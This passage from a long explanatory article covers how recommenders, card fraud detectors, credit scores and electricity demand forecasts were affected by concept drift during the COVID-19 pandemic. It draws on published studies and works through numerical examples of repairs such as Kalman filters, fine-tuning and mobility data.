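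However, most of the simulated recommenders gave less varied recommendations as the event went on. According to *NEST*, the bias toward popular items may help users whom the event has affected but deprive others of a normal experience. For example, a cyclist who still wants bicycle parts may be shown masks. Recommenders had this weakness before the pandemic. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Kowald, 2024) finds that collaborative filtering recommends popular items more often and is less accurate for people with little interest in them. *NEST* proposes an ensemble that switches to whichever algorithm works best at each stage of the event.

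The simulation tests how recommenders respond if customers herd. It cannot show that real customers did, because the researchers changed the ratings themselves. Ma and colleagues found the same link between fewer communities and higher accuracy in real film ratings from before the pandemic, though they report it for only one algorithm. In the Austrian data, readers crowded onto fewer articles and accuracy rose, which would fit the later stage of the simulation.

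### Recommendations that create their own evidence

In that experiment, the crisis changes the ratings and the recommenders respond to them. On a real platform, recommendations also influence what people choose, and the next model learns from those choices. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) represents this with a probability η (eta). With probability η, a user picks from the recommended list, and otherwise the user picks according to their own taste. For crisis items such as masks, a simplified version is

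s = η · r + (1 − η) · d,

where s is the share of logged purchases that go to crisis items, r is their share of the recommendations, and d is the share people would buy without any recommendations.

Suppose half of all purchases follow a recommendation (η = 0.5), and each week the system recommends crisis items in proportion to their share of the previous week's purchases. During the panic, crisis items make up 40% of both unprompted demand (d) and logged purchases. Once people have all the masks they need, d drops to 10%, but the logged share falls to 25% in the first week, 17.5% in the second and about 14% in the third. The sudden drop in unprompted demand therefore looks gradual in the log.

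If the system favors popular items, the error never disappears. For example, if it recommends crisis items at 1.5 times their share of the previous week's purchases, their share of the log settles at 20%, twice the true figure. At that point, crisis items make up 30% of the recommendations, and 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. A shorter training window does not help, because the newest data contain the same distortion as the older data.

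Researchers can rarely tell from real logs how large η is. Heaven reported that most people who searched for masks on Amazon in April 2020 bought its new number one bestseller, a pack of 50. Its rank may have attracted buyers, whose purchases then kept it at the top. It may also have been one of the few masks in stock. Either way, the purchase records would look much the same, and a model trained on them would learn that people looking for masks want that pack.

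### Few published figures

No large music, video or shopping platform appears to have published its recommender's error before and after March 2020. Outsiders have no access to the companies' live systems, so they can neither measure this error themselves nor check the results of the companies' experiments. For this reason, Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, expect most research to keep relying on offline evaluation, which tests whether a recommender can predict choices users have already made. They call it an imperfect proxy for performance with live users, and add that flawed test designs are common because later papers copy them from earlier ones.

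The restaurant and news studies are both of this kind, and the feedback loop affects such tests as well as training. *Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems* (2014) explains that once a system is running, some of the choices in its log are responses to its own recommendations. The system can easily predict those choices, so the test can overestimate its quality. In the example above, a model that learned the inflated 20% share for crisis items would look accurate because the test data would contain the same 20%.

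One company, the American food delivery service Grubhub, did publish a test with live users. Grubhub earns 80% of its revenue through recommendations. *Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (Egg, 2021) compared a recommender that was never retrained with others retrained weekly or daily. Recommendations led to purchases 2.5% more often with weekly retraining and 20.3% more often with daily retraining.

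Egg lists the pandemic as one cause of the drift, along with holidays, changing interests and changes in the restaurants on offer. But the paper does not date the experiment or compare it with a period before the pandemic, so the share of the drift due to COVID-19 is unknown. Almost all of the gain disappeared when retraining was weekly instead of daily. Slow changes in people's taste for food are unlikely to produce so large a gap, but restaurants opening, closing or joining the service daily might.

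## 2020 to 2021: fraud detection and bank models under changed spending

A recommender trained on outdated behavior shows people things they do not want, but a fraud detector with the same problem can block their payments. Someone using a stolen card usually spends differently from its owner, so fraud detectors treat unusual spending as a sign of fraud. When millions of cardholders changed their spending in spring 2020, their legitimate purchases could look like fraud too.

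In the UK, offline card spending fell by over 40% in April 2020 compared with a year earlier, according to *Levelling Down and the COVID-19 Lockdowns* (2020). Online spending rose by only 2.4% that month, because people had already stockpiled and retailers could not deliver much more. By November, online spending was up by more than 50%.

### Garden tools and false alarms

Fraud detectors don't usually flag customers for spending less. David Excell, the founder of Featurespace, told Heaven that people's spending was "a contraction of their old habits". They still bought things on Amazon and subscribed to Netflix. Expensive purchases and spending in new places raise suspicion, and people did less of both. The exception was a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. A detector might flag these because they were mid-priced and out of character for the customer, so Featurespace's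 engineers stepped in to adjust for them. Excell gave no count of false alarms.

A small rise in the false-alarm rate matters a great deal because fraud is rare. Take an invented example in which 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent and the detector catches 800 of them. The share of alerts that are real is

caught frauds / (caught frauds + false alarms).

| False-alarm rate | Frauds caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
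|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of honest payments | 800 | 4,995 | about 14% |
| 2% of honest payments | 800 | 19,980 | about 4% |

The detector catches fraud as well as before, but its alerts have risen from 5,795 to 20,780. If investigators can still check only 5,795 and pick them at random, they will find about 223 of the 800 frauds among the alerts.

The 14% is realistic for normal times. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) reports that the same share, called precision, was about 12% for the system at the Spanish bank BBVA. In the data studied, false alarms cost the bank an estimated €319,000 and missed frauds €125,000. The false-alarm estimate assumes that half of the wrongly flagged payments never go through on the card, so the bank loses its 1.75% fee on them, and it leaves out the cost to the customer.

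### What happened to real detectors

American Express had a new fraud model ready in February 2020. Changed spending then triggered new alerts, according to Tech Brew's *Amex’s Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021). Staff manually overrode the alerts for certain kinds of payment while the modeling team reworked the model. The rollout should have taken about three months but took nearly a year, and the model reached all 112 million cards in January 2021. The delay is a poor measure of how badly the model failed, because cloud computing capacity was also short and testing a single idea could take up to a month.

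Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, reported the opposite almost three months into the crisis. It said that its alert rates had stayed flat and that it caught as much fraud as before, without changing any thresholds. It credited models that compare each card with its own history and training data that included peaks such as Black Friday. The company was defending its product. It also described both the alert rate and the number of alerts as stable, which cannot both be exactly true if the number of payments fell steeply.

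Feedzai's method does explain why a lockdown might cause little trouble at first. One of its inputs compares a card's recent spending with its average over the previous six or eight weeks. In simplified form,

ratio = spending in the past week / average weekly spending in the past eight weeks.

If someone who normally spends $500 a week cuts back to $200, the ratio of their current spending to their average is 0.4, which looks safe. After eight weeks of lockdown their average is $200, so going back to $500 gives a ratio of 2.5, which looks suspicious even though they have only resumed an old habit. Feedzai acknowledged that a sudden reopening would have been harder for its models than the gradual one it was seeing.

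Few independent measurements exist. Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, used online card payments from a major French bank. They trained several models on a data set that begins in 2018, then tested them on other payments from that set and on a second set from 2020 and 2021. One model, LightGBM, combines many decision trees and learns from payments labeled as honest or fraudulent. The others were anomaly detectors, trained only on honest payments. The table shows the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks frauds above honest payments, for LightGBM and three of these detectors. As with the airline's model, guessing would score 50%.

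| Model | Country A, earlier data | Country A, 2020–21 | Country B, earlier data | Country B, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 90.0% | 66.5% | 93.5% | 75.5% |
| ECOD | 62.2% | 62.5% | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Isolation forest | 64.1% | 60.6% | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 68.9% | 55.6% | 65.9% | 49.3% |

In theory, anomaly detectors should handle new kinds of fraud well because they don't need past examples, but Thimonier and colleagues note that this assumes only fraudulent behavior changes. In these data, honest payments had changed too, and two of the three detectors did no better than guessing in country B. ECOD's performance stayed stable, but it had been poor from the start.

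The pandemic probably accounts for only part of LightGBM's decline. Fraudsters had also had time, perhaps two years or more, to change their methods. The researchers did not run a separate test on payments from late 2019, which could have shown how much accuracy the model loses in a normal year.

### Honest customers and adaptive fraudsters

Tax and colleagues distinguish natural drift, such as honest customers changing their habits in a pandemic, from adversarial drift, in which fraudsters change their methods to get past the detector. Honest customers mostly change for reasons unrelated to the detector. Adversarial drift tends to be gradual, because fraudsters shift toward the methods that work, though they occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the detector still stops them.

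Both kinds can change how likely a given payment is to be fraudulent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank normally processes 100 first-time purchases of power tools a month, and 10 of them are made with stolen cards. During lockdown there are 1,000 such purchases, and still 10 are fraudulent. The probability that a first-time purchase of power tools is fraudulent has fallen from 10% to 1%, which is concept drift caused entirely by the change in honest customers' spending.

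The bank should now treat these purchases as less suspicious. But if it does, fraudsters may start buying power tools, and 100 more fraudulent purchases would bring the probability of fraud back to 10%. The total would rise only from 1,000 to 1,100, which the bank could easily mistake for a small increase in legitimate purchases. Drift caused by customers and drift caused by fraudsters call for opposite responses, but payment counts barely distinguish them. Tax and colleagues list as an open problem how to raise an alarm only when fraudsters change their behavior.

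According to Feedzai, the amount of fraud held steady while payments fell, because many fraudsters already worked remotely. If that was true elsewhere, changes in honest customers' behavior caused most of the early drift.

### Why banks could not retrain at once

The bank has to wait to find out whether the 1,000 tool purchases are honest. Its own investigations take minutes to days, and notifications from card issuers take days to weeks. Honest payments take longest to confirm because nobody reports that a payment was fine. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains that fraud labels arrive quickly, but most honest payments count as honest only after a fixed waiting period. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly use waiting periods of 120 days or more when they evaluate fraud models. With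 a 120-day period, a drill bought on March 20, 2020, would not count as an honest purchase until July 18.

A bank that retrained in April therefore had two poor options. It could train only on payments with confirmed labels, but nearly all the recent tool purchases among them would be fraudulent, even though nearly all such purchases were legitimate. Or it could treat every payment without a complaint as legitimate, which would teach the model to accept fraud that cardholders had not yet noticed. Instacart, by contrast, could shorten its training window to days because its shoppers reported immediately whether an item was on the shelf.

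Blocking a payment makes matters worse, because the bank then only suspects that it was fraudulent. If a detector blocks every first purchase of power tools, the bank gets no evidence that the detector is wrong. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from simple delay. Measured accuracy is only out of date when a label's arrival depends on neither the model's decision nor whether the payment was fraudulent, but it is biased if the arrival depends on either.

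One remedy is to approve a small random share of payments regardless of their score, which gives an unbiased sample but lets some fraud through. Card issuers can also get labels faster by texting cardholders to ask whether a payment was theirs. American Express changed its new model so that it could analyze such answers sooner.

Monitoring only the inputs would quickly reveal a tenfold rise in tool purchases. But like the scan of airline bookings, it misses a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), when the inputs themselves stay the same, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Software that estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own confidence typically gives estimates that are too high when this relationship changes.

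### The Bank of England survey

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of the banks, or about nine of the 26, reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*).

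The question covered all uses of machine learning, from customer service to lending, so the 35% is not a failure rate for fraud detection. Banks could say whether an effect was small or large, but not how much accuracy their models had lost. Bholat and colleagues think the likely causes were large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage relief, and note that traditional models needed recalibrating too.

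The other answers suggest that few banks saw their models as beyond repair. Half said machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important. About a third reported more applications in use than before the pandemic. Around a third said the pandemic had a positive effect on their planned investment in financial crime applications, which include fraud detection.

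The 35% figure may be too low because of its timing. In mid-August, a bank with a 120-day window had complete fraud labels only for payments made up to mid-April. Models that predict loan defaults over the next year or two had hardly been tested against pandemic outcomes. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) called for more continuous monitoring instead of one-off validation.

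### When a missed payment stopped counting

Lenders use records of past borrowing to predict who will repay. In 2020 many governments and banks let borrowers pause their payments, which was called a payment holiday in the UK and forbearance in the United States. FinRegLab's *Disaster Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020) explains that under the US CARES Act, if borrowers kept to the terms of this relief, lenders had to report their accounts as having the same status as before the pandemic. A borrower with this relief who had been up to date in February and paid nothing in May still appeared up to date.

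An invented example shows what this does to a model. Suppose 2% of borrowers who are making their payments will default within two years, compared with 20% of those who have paused. Before the pandemic, everyone recorded as up to date was paying, so the record implied a 2% risk. If 10% of them have now paused, the same record implies a risk of

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

A model trained on earlier data would still predict 2%. It also could not identify the riskier borrowers, because the record no longer distinguishes them.

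The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, examined about five million credit records and found that new delinquencies (overdue debts) fell nationally between March and June 2020, despite the jump in unemployment. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, studied the Equifax Risk Score, which predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The average household score, which had been flat at around 712, rose by seven points from March to September 2020, although unemployment had reached 14.8% in April. The 5th percentile rose by 16 points and the 75th by only three. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, scores took three years to achieve the same relative increase.

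Forbearance protected the scores of people who stopped paying, but too few households used it to change the average much. The average rose mainly because people used less of their credit card limits. A 10-percentage-point fall in the share of the limit used was associated with a score about nine points higher. Kowalik and colleagues estimate that lower card use explains 30% to 45% of the second-quarter rise, depending on the household's initial score. They attribute the lower use to government payments and to lockdowns, which left people with fewer ways to spend. A household whose card balance fell because restaurants were closed got the same boost to its score as one that had become more careful with money.

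The distortion was more direct for borrowers in forbearance. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that credit scores rose by an average of 14 points among homeowners who had paused their mortgage payments and by seven among those who had not, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021). About 8% of borrowers were already behind when they entered forbearance, and lenders then reported the vast majority of them as up to date.

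A Brazilian study tried to locate the shift. Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, used monthly data on a million people from August 2019 to May 2020. The outcome, Y, was whether a person would be 30 days late on a debt within the next three months, and the inputs, X, included how punctually they had paid their card bills. The method measures the difference between two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical and splits into two parts:

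KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X).

The first part measures covariate shift, and the second measures concept drift. Covariate shift had been growing since before the pandemic, as people's use of credit changed with the economy. Starting with the data from February 2020, whose outcomes fall in the first months of the crisis, changes in the outcome and in its link to the inputs made up a larger share of the total. Polo and colleagues "speculate" that longer payment deadlines and lower interest rates were the reason, but did not test this.

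Models could also overestimate risk. *DriftSurf* (2020) argues that a lending model trained before the lockdown would rate people as bad risks because they had temporarily lost their jobs or used up their savings. The paper gives no measurements for this claim, but it does not conflict with the rise in credit scores. Those scores rely on borrowing records, whereas the lending model also uses employment and savings.

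The records stayed hard to interpret after the relief ended. By the third quarter of 2023, US delinquency rates on car loans and credit cards had risen above their pre-pandemic levels, and the rate on car loans to borrowers with low (subprime) scores was the highest since 2000. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) links the subprime figures to borrowers moving between score bands. If the safer borrowers in the lowest band move up, the delinquency rate among those who remain rises even if nobody's behavior changes.

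### Were some customers hit harder?

A person who had always paid cash in shops had no record of buying online, so a first online order in April 2020 could look suspicious to a fraud detector. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) argues that this hurt poor and nonwhite Americans most, since they were more likely to pay cash in stores. But it says only that a detector "may have been more likely" to flag their purchases, and gives no false-alarm rates. Its summary of the evidence from banks is also unreliable, because it reports an expected slowdown in AI investment, whereas in the Bank of England survey 23% of banks had raised funding for planned projects and 11.5% had cut it.

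The mechanism is plausible, though its strength depends on the detector. Feedzai maintains that its models usually give a low fraud score even to a type of merchant they have never encountered, because the great majority of payments are honest. Measuring the effect would require the false-alarm rate for each group:

honest payments flagged / all honest payments.

Companies rarely have the data for this. Tax and colleagues note that online retailers often do not record customers' race or sex. Confirmed labels also arrive late for all customers. The French bank study's data cannot be used for this either, because the researchers removed every card with fewer than 50 payments, which excluded most people who had only just started to pay online.

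## 2020 to 2022: electricity forecasts and the repairs that worked

Grid operators soon learn how much electricity people used, while a bank can wait months to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. Storing electricity is expensive, so supply has to match demand at every moment, and operators forecast demand a day ahead to decide which power plants to run. Many publish both their forecasts and the actual figures, so outsiders can test the same model before, during and after a lockdown. This is rarely possible with grocery sales or card payments.

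Narajewski and Ziel (2020), in *Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns*, estimated what demand in five European countries would have been without the shutdowns. Closing schools and universities had no visible effect on Italian demand. Demand fell after the government imposed a national quarantine and closed non-essential shops, and fell further when factories stopped. In Italy, France, Spain and Poland, the morning peak flattened but the evening peak remained. In all five countries, demand also began to rise later in the morning, probably because people got up later.

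These changes affected some operators' forecasts more than others'. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) reports that California's day-ahead forecasts were 1.28% too high in April 2019 and 5.39% too high in April 2020, even after a month of lockdown and manual corrections. Germany's forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, so the error changed direction but did not grow. Germany was also the only one of the five countries where Narajewski and Ziel found the weekly pattern almost unchanged.

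### A French model under lockdown

The most detailed test comes from three researchers at EDF, the main French electricity provider. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, started from a generalized additive model, the type EDF mainly uses for its forecasts. In simplified form,

demand = f₁(time of year) + f₂(temperature) + … + a · (demand a day earlier) + b · (demand a week earlier) + noise.

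Each f is a smooth curve learned from past data. One such curve shows how France's electricity use rises as the weather gets colder. The number a depends on the day of the week. Each of the 48 half-hours of the day has its own model, fitted to data from January 2012 to August 2019.

They measured the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average of

|actual demand − forecast| / actual demand.

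The electricity forecast error was 1.39% from September 2019 to March 15, 2020. It rose to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, from March 16 to April 15, and was 3.12% from April 16 to June 7. EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. The test used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in real operation would have been somewhat larger in all three periods.

The model kept forecasting too much demand, even though it received the previous day's demand as an input, because it had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next. France usually uses much more electricity on a Monday than on a Sunday, so the model added the usual increase to Sunday's figure. Under lockdown every day resembled a Saturday, and most of that increase did not occur. The calendar and the weather were ordinary, so this is a clear case of concept drift.

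A more elaborate version of the error correction Lucas described predicts the next error from the pattern of past ones. In the first month, it reduced the French model's error only from 4.83% to 4.28%.

### Forgetting, filtering and fine-tuning

Obst and colleagues tried several ways of adapting the model itself. Two of them keep the shape of every learned curve and only rescale its effect:

forecast = θ₀ + θ₁ · (effect 1) + θ₂ · (effect 2) + …

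This leaves about ten multipliers (the θs) to adjust instead of the many coefficients that define the curves, so a few days of new data can improve the forecasts.

Exponential forgetting chooses the multipliers that would have minimized past squared errors, giving less weight to older days. A day s days back has weight e^(−μs). With μ = 0.1, a week-old observation counts about half as much as a new one, and a month-old observation about 5% as much. The method reduced the error to 3.94% in the first month and 1.97% afterwards. Its weakness was that the researchers had chosen μ using the last year of the training data, when demand was changing slowly.

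The Kalman filter instead keeps a running estimate of each multiplier, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Every day it makes a forecast, compares it with actual demand and corrects the estimates, by more if they are uncertain. If there is only one unknown, the level of demand, the steps are:

- gain = P / (P + σ²)
- new estimate = old estimate + gain × (actual demand − old estimate)
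- new P = P − gain × P + Q

P is the uncertainty of the estimate, σ² is the variance of random daily noise, and Q is the extra uncertainty added each day because the true level may have moved.

Suppose the estimate is 60, P is 0.1, σ² is 1 and Q is 0. Demand then drops by 10, to 50. The gain is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so the estimate falls by only 0.9, to 59.1. The filter treats most of the drop as noise because the level has been stable for a long time.

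An operator who knows that a lockdown is starting can declare a break by adding 1 to P beforehand. The gain becomes 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, and the same drop moves the estimate by 5.2, to 54.8. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens next:

| What happens to demand | Break declared? | Estimate after 1 day | Estimate after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 | No | 59.1 | 55.0 |
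| Stays at 50 | Yes | 54.8 | 50.8 |
| Returns to 60 the next day | No | 59.1 | 59.5 |
| Returns to 60 the next day | Yes | 54.8 | 59.1 |

If the drop lasts, the filter's forecast is still 5 units too high after ten days without a declared break, and almost right with one. But if the drop was a one-day anomaly, such as a strike or a faulty meter, declaring a break makes the next day's forecast 5.2 units too low instead of 0.9, and the error doesn't fall below 1 until the tenth day. After the first day, the demand data are the same in both cases, so the justification for declaring a break has to come from outside the data, namely from the news that the government has ordered people to stay at home.

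In the French study, with Q set to 0, declaring a break reduced the filter's first-month error from 4.81%, hardly better than the original model's, to 2.79%. With Q estimated from pre-pandemic data, the error was 3.66% without a break and 2.73% with one. The researchers dated the break to March 16, the day before the lockdown officially began, because people's behavior had already changed. An operator would have had to notice that change at the time.

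Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's coefficients, including those that define the curves. Training a new model on a few weeks of lockdown would not work, since those weeks contain no summer or winter. Fine-tuning therefore starts from the old coefficients and takes 50 to 100 small steps, each changing them in the direction that most reduces the squared error on the new data. Stopping early leaves the coefficients close to their old values wherever the new data contain little information about them. For instance, fine-tuning on a cool month of lockdown barely changes the model's estimate of demand in a heat wave.

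This achieved 2.78% in the first month and 1.80% afterwards, close to the results of the Kalman filter with a break. Only the coefficients for past demand changed noticeably. The Monday coefficient fell most, as expected if Mondays were no longer much busier than Sundays.

| Method | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Exponential forgetting | 3.94% | 1.97% |
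| Kalman filter, Q above 0 | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, Q above 0, declared break | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Adjustment from Italy | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Adjustment from Italy, then fine-tuning | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination without the Saturday forecast | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Weighted combination with the Saturday forecast | 2.54% | 1.49% |

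### What Italy's lockdown could predict

Filters and fine-tuning need data from the new situation, and on the first day of lockdown there are almost none. Italy, however, had locked down on March 9, a week before France. Obst and colleagues built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on the Italian data from February 28 onward, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They multiplied the changes by the ratio of French to Italian electricity use and added them to the French coefficients:

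new French coefficient = old French coefficient + ρ × (change in the Italian coefficient).

The adjustment worked well at first. On March 16 and 17, the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 1,984 megawatts (MW) with the adjustment. The error was 3,005 MW for the original model and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break, which had too little lockdown data to adapt.

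Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand. Because the adjustment kept following Italy, the adjusted model's error from April 16 to June 7 was 6.09%, almost twice that of the unadjusted model. The two countries' lockdowns had similar effects on demand in the first days, but later French demand also depended on how quickly France itself was recovering, which could not be inferred from the Italian data. Fine-tuning the adjusted model on French data reduced the error to 1.72%.

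### Every day a Saturday

The daily pattern of demand under lockdown looked like a Saturday's, so the researchers also ran the original model as if every day were a Saturday. This was worse than leaving the model unchanged, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. The forecasts were too low, perhaps because the model had learned that demand falls from Friday to Saturday and applied that fall every day.

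Yet the Saturday forecast was valuable in a weighted combination of 12 forecasts. The method keeps updating the weights according to how much each forecast would have improved the combination so far. Without the Saturday forecast, the combination's error in the first month was 3.01%, worse than the best single filter. The other forecasts tended to be too high, and a weighted average of forecasts that are all too high is also too high.

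Suppose demand is 50, the adaptive forecasts are all 53 and the Saturday forecast is 45. The Saturday forecast has the largest error, but giving it a weight of 3/8 and the others a total of 5/8 produces

5/8 × 53 + 3/8 × 45 = 50.

Including the Saturday forecast reduced the combination's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%, the best result of any method. By the second period, the adaptive forecasts had mostly lost their upward bias, so the Saturday forecast had less to offset, and including it raised the error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%. Both second-period errors were close to the original model's pre-pandemic error of 1.39%.

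A similar idea worked on its own in New York State. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, trained three kinds of neural network only on weekends from before the stay-at-home order of March 22, 2020, and tested them on the ten weeks after it. Compared with training on all days, this reduced one network's error from 5.32% to 3.85% and the other two networks' errors from 4.48% to 4.04% and from 4.85% to 4.13%. The method needed no data from the lockdown, but it relied on a guess that electricity demand under the order would resemble weekend demand.

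### A forecasting competition

In the French study, the same researchers designed the repairs and chose how to test them. A 2021 competition gave a more independent comparison. Its organizers supplied almost four years of electricity data from an undisclosed city and asked for forecasts of hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead. The test covered 30 days from January 18, 2021, and teams received each new day's data only after submitting their forecast for it.

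Of 239 people or teams that registered, 20 finished. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) reports that only nine did significantly better than a simple benchmark that copied demand from the most recent day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). All the teams used data from recent days, either to update their models or as inputs to them. The winners were de Vilmarest and Goude, who wrote the French study with one co-author. The leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* lists their mean absolute error as 10.84 MW, 30% below the benchmark's 15.52 MW. The city's average demand was 1,100 MW.

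The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, again used state-space models, which include the Kalman filter and allow hidden quantities such as the multipliers to change over time. They applied the filter to several kinds of model, including a neural network in which only the last layer could change, and combined the forecasts. Their *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) also shows that declaring a break can make forecasts worse. For the additive model with Q set to 0, a break on March 1, 2020, raised the error in early 2021 from 17.0 to 28.4 MW. One likely reason is that the filter then gave little weight to earlier data and treated the lockdown and the following winter as one stable period. With Q above 0, the break reduced the error slightly, from 15.3 to 14.3 MW.

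A filter with a larger Q and no declared break did better still, at 12.4 MW. A newer version that estimates from the data how fast the multipliers are changing achieved 12.7 MW. Declaring a break helped most in the first weeks of lockdown, when the filter had to make a large adjustment quickly. Ten months later, the filter's ability to keep adjusting mattered more.

The competition tested forecasts in the aftermath of the shock. Without updates, De Vilmarest and Goude's additive model had an error of 22.7 MW in early 2021, up from 19.3 MW in January and February 2020. This increase was much smaller than the one in France during lockdown.

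Human judgment did not improve the winning forecasts either. De Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their method during the 30 days, once switching to a single model because it had done well the week before. Their error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept their first method. They concluded that they should have trusted the automatic weights. Their changes relied on the same recent errors that the weights already used, whereas in spring 2020 people had helped by supplying the date of the lockdown, which was missing from the data.

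For the third-placed entry, described in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, Ziel (2021) trained each model on eight windows, from 28 to 1,123 days long, and weighted the resulting forecasts by their recent accuracy. He therefore didn't have to choose one window, and could postpone deciding whether to keep pandemic data, a decision many companies later faced.

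### Adding data on people's movements

With the repairs described so far, a model learns about a change from its effect on demand. Another approach is to give the model a new input that changes at the same time. Google and Apple published daily figures from mobile phones on how much people were driving, using public transit and going to work. The competition's rules banned such outside data, but several other studies tested it.

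Chen and colleagues did so for 12 regions in Europe and the United States, testing on the first half of May 2020. They report errors 3.98 times smaller than those of a standard neural network, but that network was a weak baseline because it was trained on data from 2018 and 2019 and never updated. For France, the standard network's error was 22.71%, compared with 4.1% for the new method. The French study's original additive model, also without repairs, had an error of only 3.12% from mid-April to early June, although it had the advantage of using measured temperatures.

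The paper's other results allow a fairer comparison. Averaged over the 12 regions, the errors were:

- 11.4% for the network without updates;
- 11.3% for a network trained on data from February 15 to April 30, 2020;
- 5.4% for a network trained on the same weeks with mobility data added;
- 3.1% when networks for similar regions also shared some of their layers.

Adding mobility data roughly halved the error of a network trained on the same period. Sharing layers across the regions' networks helped because regions locked down and reopened at different times, so each network could learn from conditions its own region had not yet experienced.

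The gain was smaller in New York City. In Ruan, Yu and colleagues' *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), a neural network's error rose from 3.10% in normal times to 8.63% between March 21 and the end of June 2020. A correction based on the previous day's mobility reduced the error to 5.25%, while the same kind of correction based on confirmed COVID-19 cases reduced it only to 7.34%. Updating the network with new observations did not help, and the error was 8.73%. The researchers appear to have updated it once, with about two weeks of data, whereas the French filter adapted every day, so this result does not contradict the French ones.

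Wang and Wang found less benefit from mobility data in New York State. Their networks had errors of 4.84% to 5.26% with mobility data and 4.04% to 4.26% with weather data instead. Mobility data seem to help most when a model has no other way to adapt quickly, and less when it already has data from days that closely resemble lockdown days, such as past weekends.

Forecasters can also use a model with a mobility input to compare scenarios. Chen and colleagues projected Seattle's demand for July 2020 and January 2021, assuming either that movement returned to 90% of normal or that it stayed where it was when they made the projections. The projected peaks for January differed by more than 300 MW. The projections don't show which scenario will happen. They also assume that the relationship between movement and demand stays the same, which would be wrong if, for example, people returned to their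 offices but companies had closed half the floors.

### The same repair for different causes

French electricity demand fell again in the winter of 2022 to 2023, to 10.6% below what temperature and season would predict. Energy prices had soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, many nuclear plants were offline, and the government was asking people to save energy. In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) searched for abrupt changes in French demand between 2018 and early 2023. The two most important were the start of this energy-saving period and the first COVID-19 lockdown.

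The two drops had different causes. In 2020 the government closed workplaces. In 2022 higher prices constrained people too, but some may also have saved energy because they believed there was a shortage or wanted to help. The same kind of repair still worked for both. In *Forecasting time series with constraints*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025) developed a method that, like the Kalman filter, keeps adjusting the multipliers of an additive model. They chose its settings using the lockdown of spring 2020, then used it to forecast the winter of the energy crisis. Its error was 1.5%, compared with 3.5% for a standard additive model that did not adapt. On the 2021 competition data, its error of 9.9 MW was lower than the winning entry's.

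An adaptive model can work for both office closures and high energy prices because its corrections depend only on the inputs and the forecast error. If a closed office and a household that turns down its heating lower demand by the same amount at the same hours, the model makes the same correction. This is enough to forecast tomorrow's demand, but predicting demand after offices reopen or prices fall requires knowing why people used less.

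Mobility data narrow down the possible causes but do not identify which one is responsible. The 2023 study of French demand used phone network data to estimate how many people were at work, and these estimates reduced the error of the best combined forecast from 1.8% to 1.6%. Demand was lower when fewer people were at work, but the researchers could not yet separate the effect of remote working from that of economic growth and employment. Someone missing from the office may prefer working at home, may have been told to, or may have lost their job.

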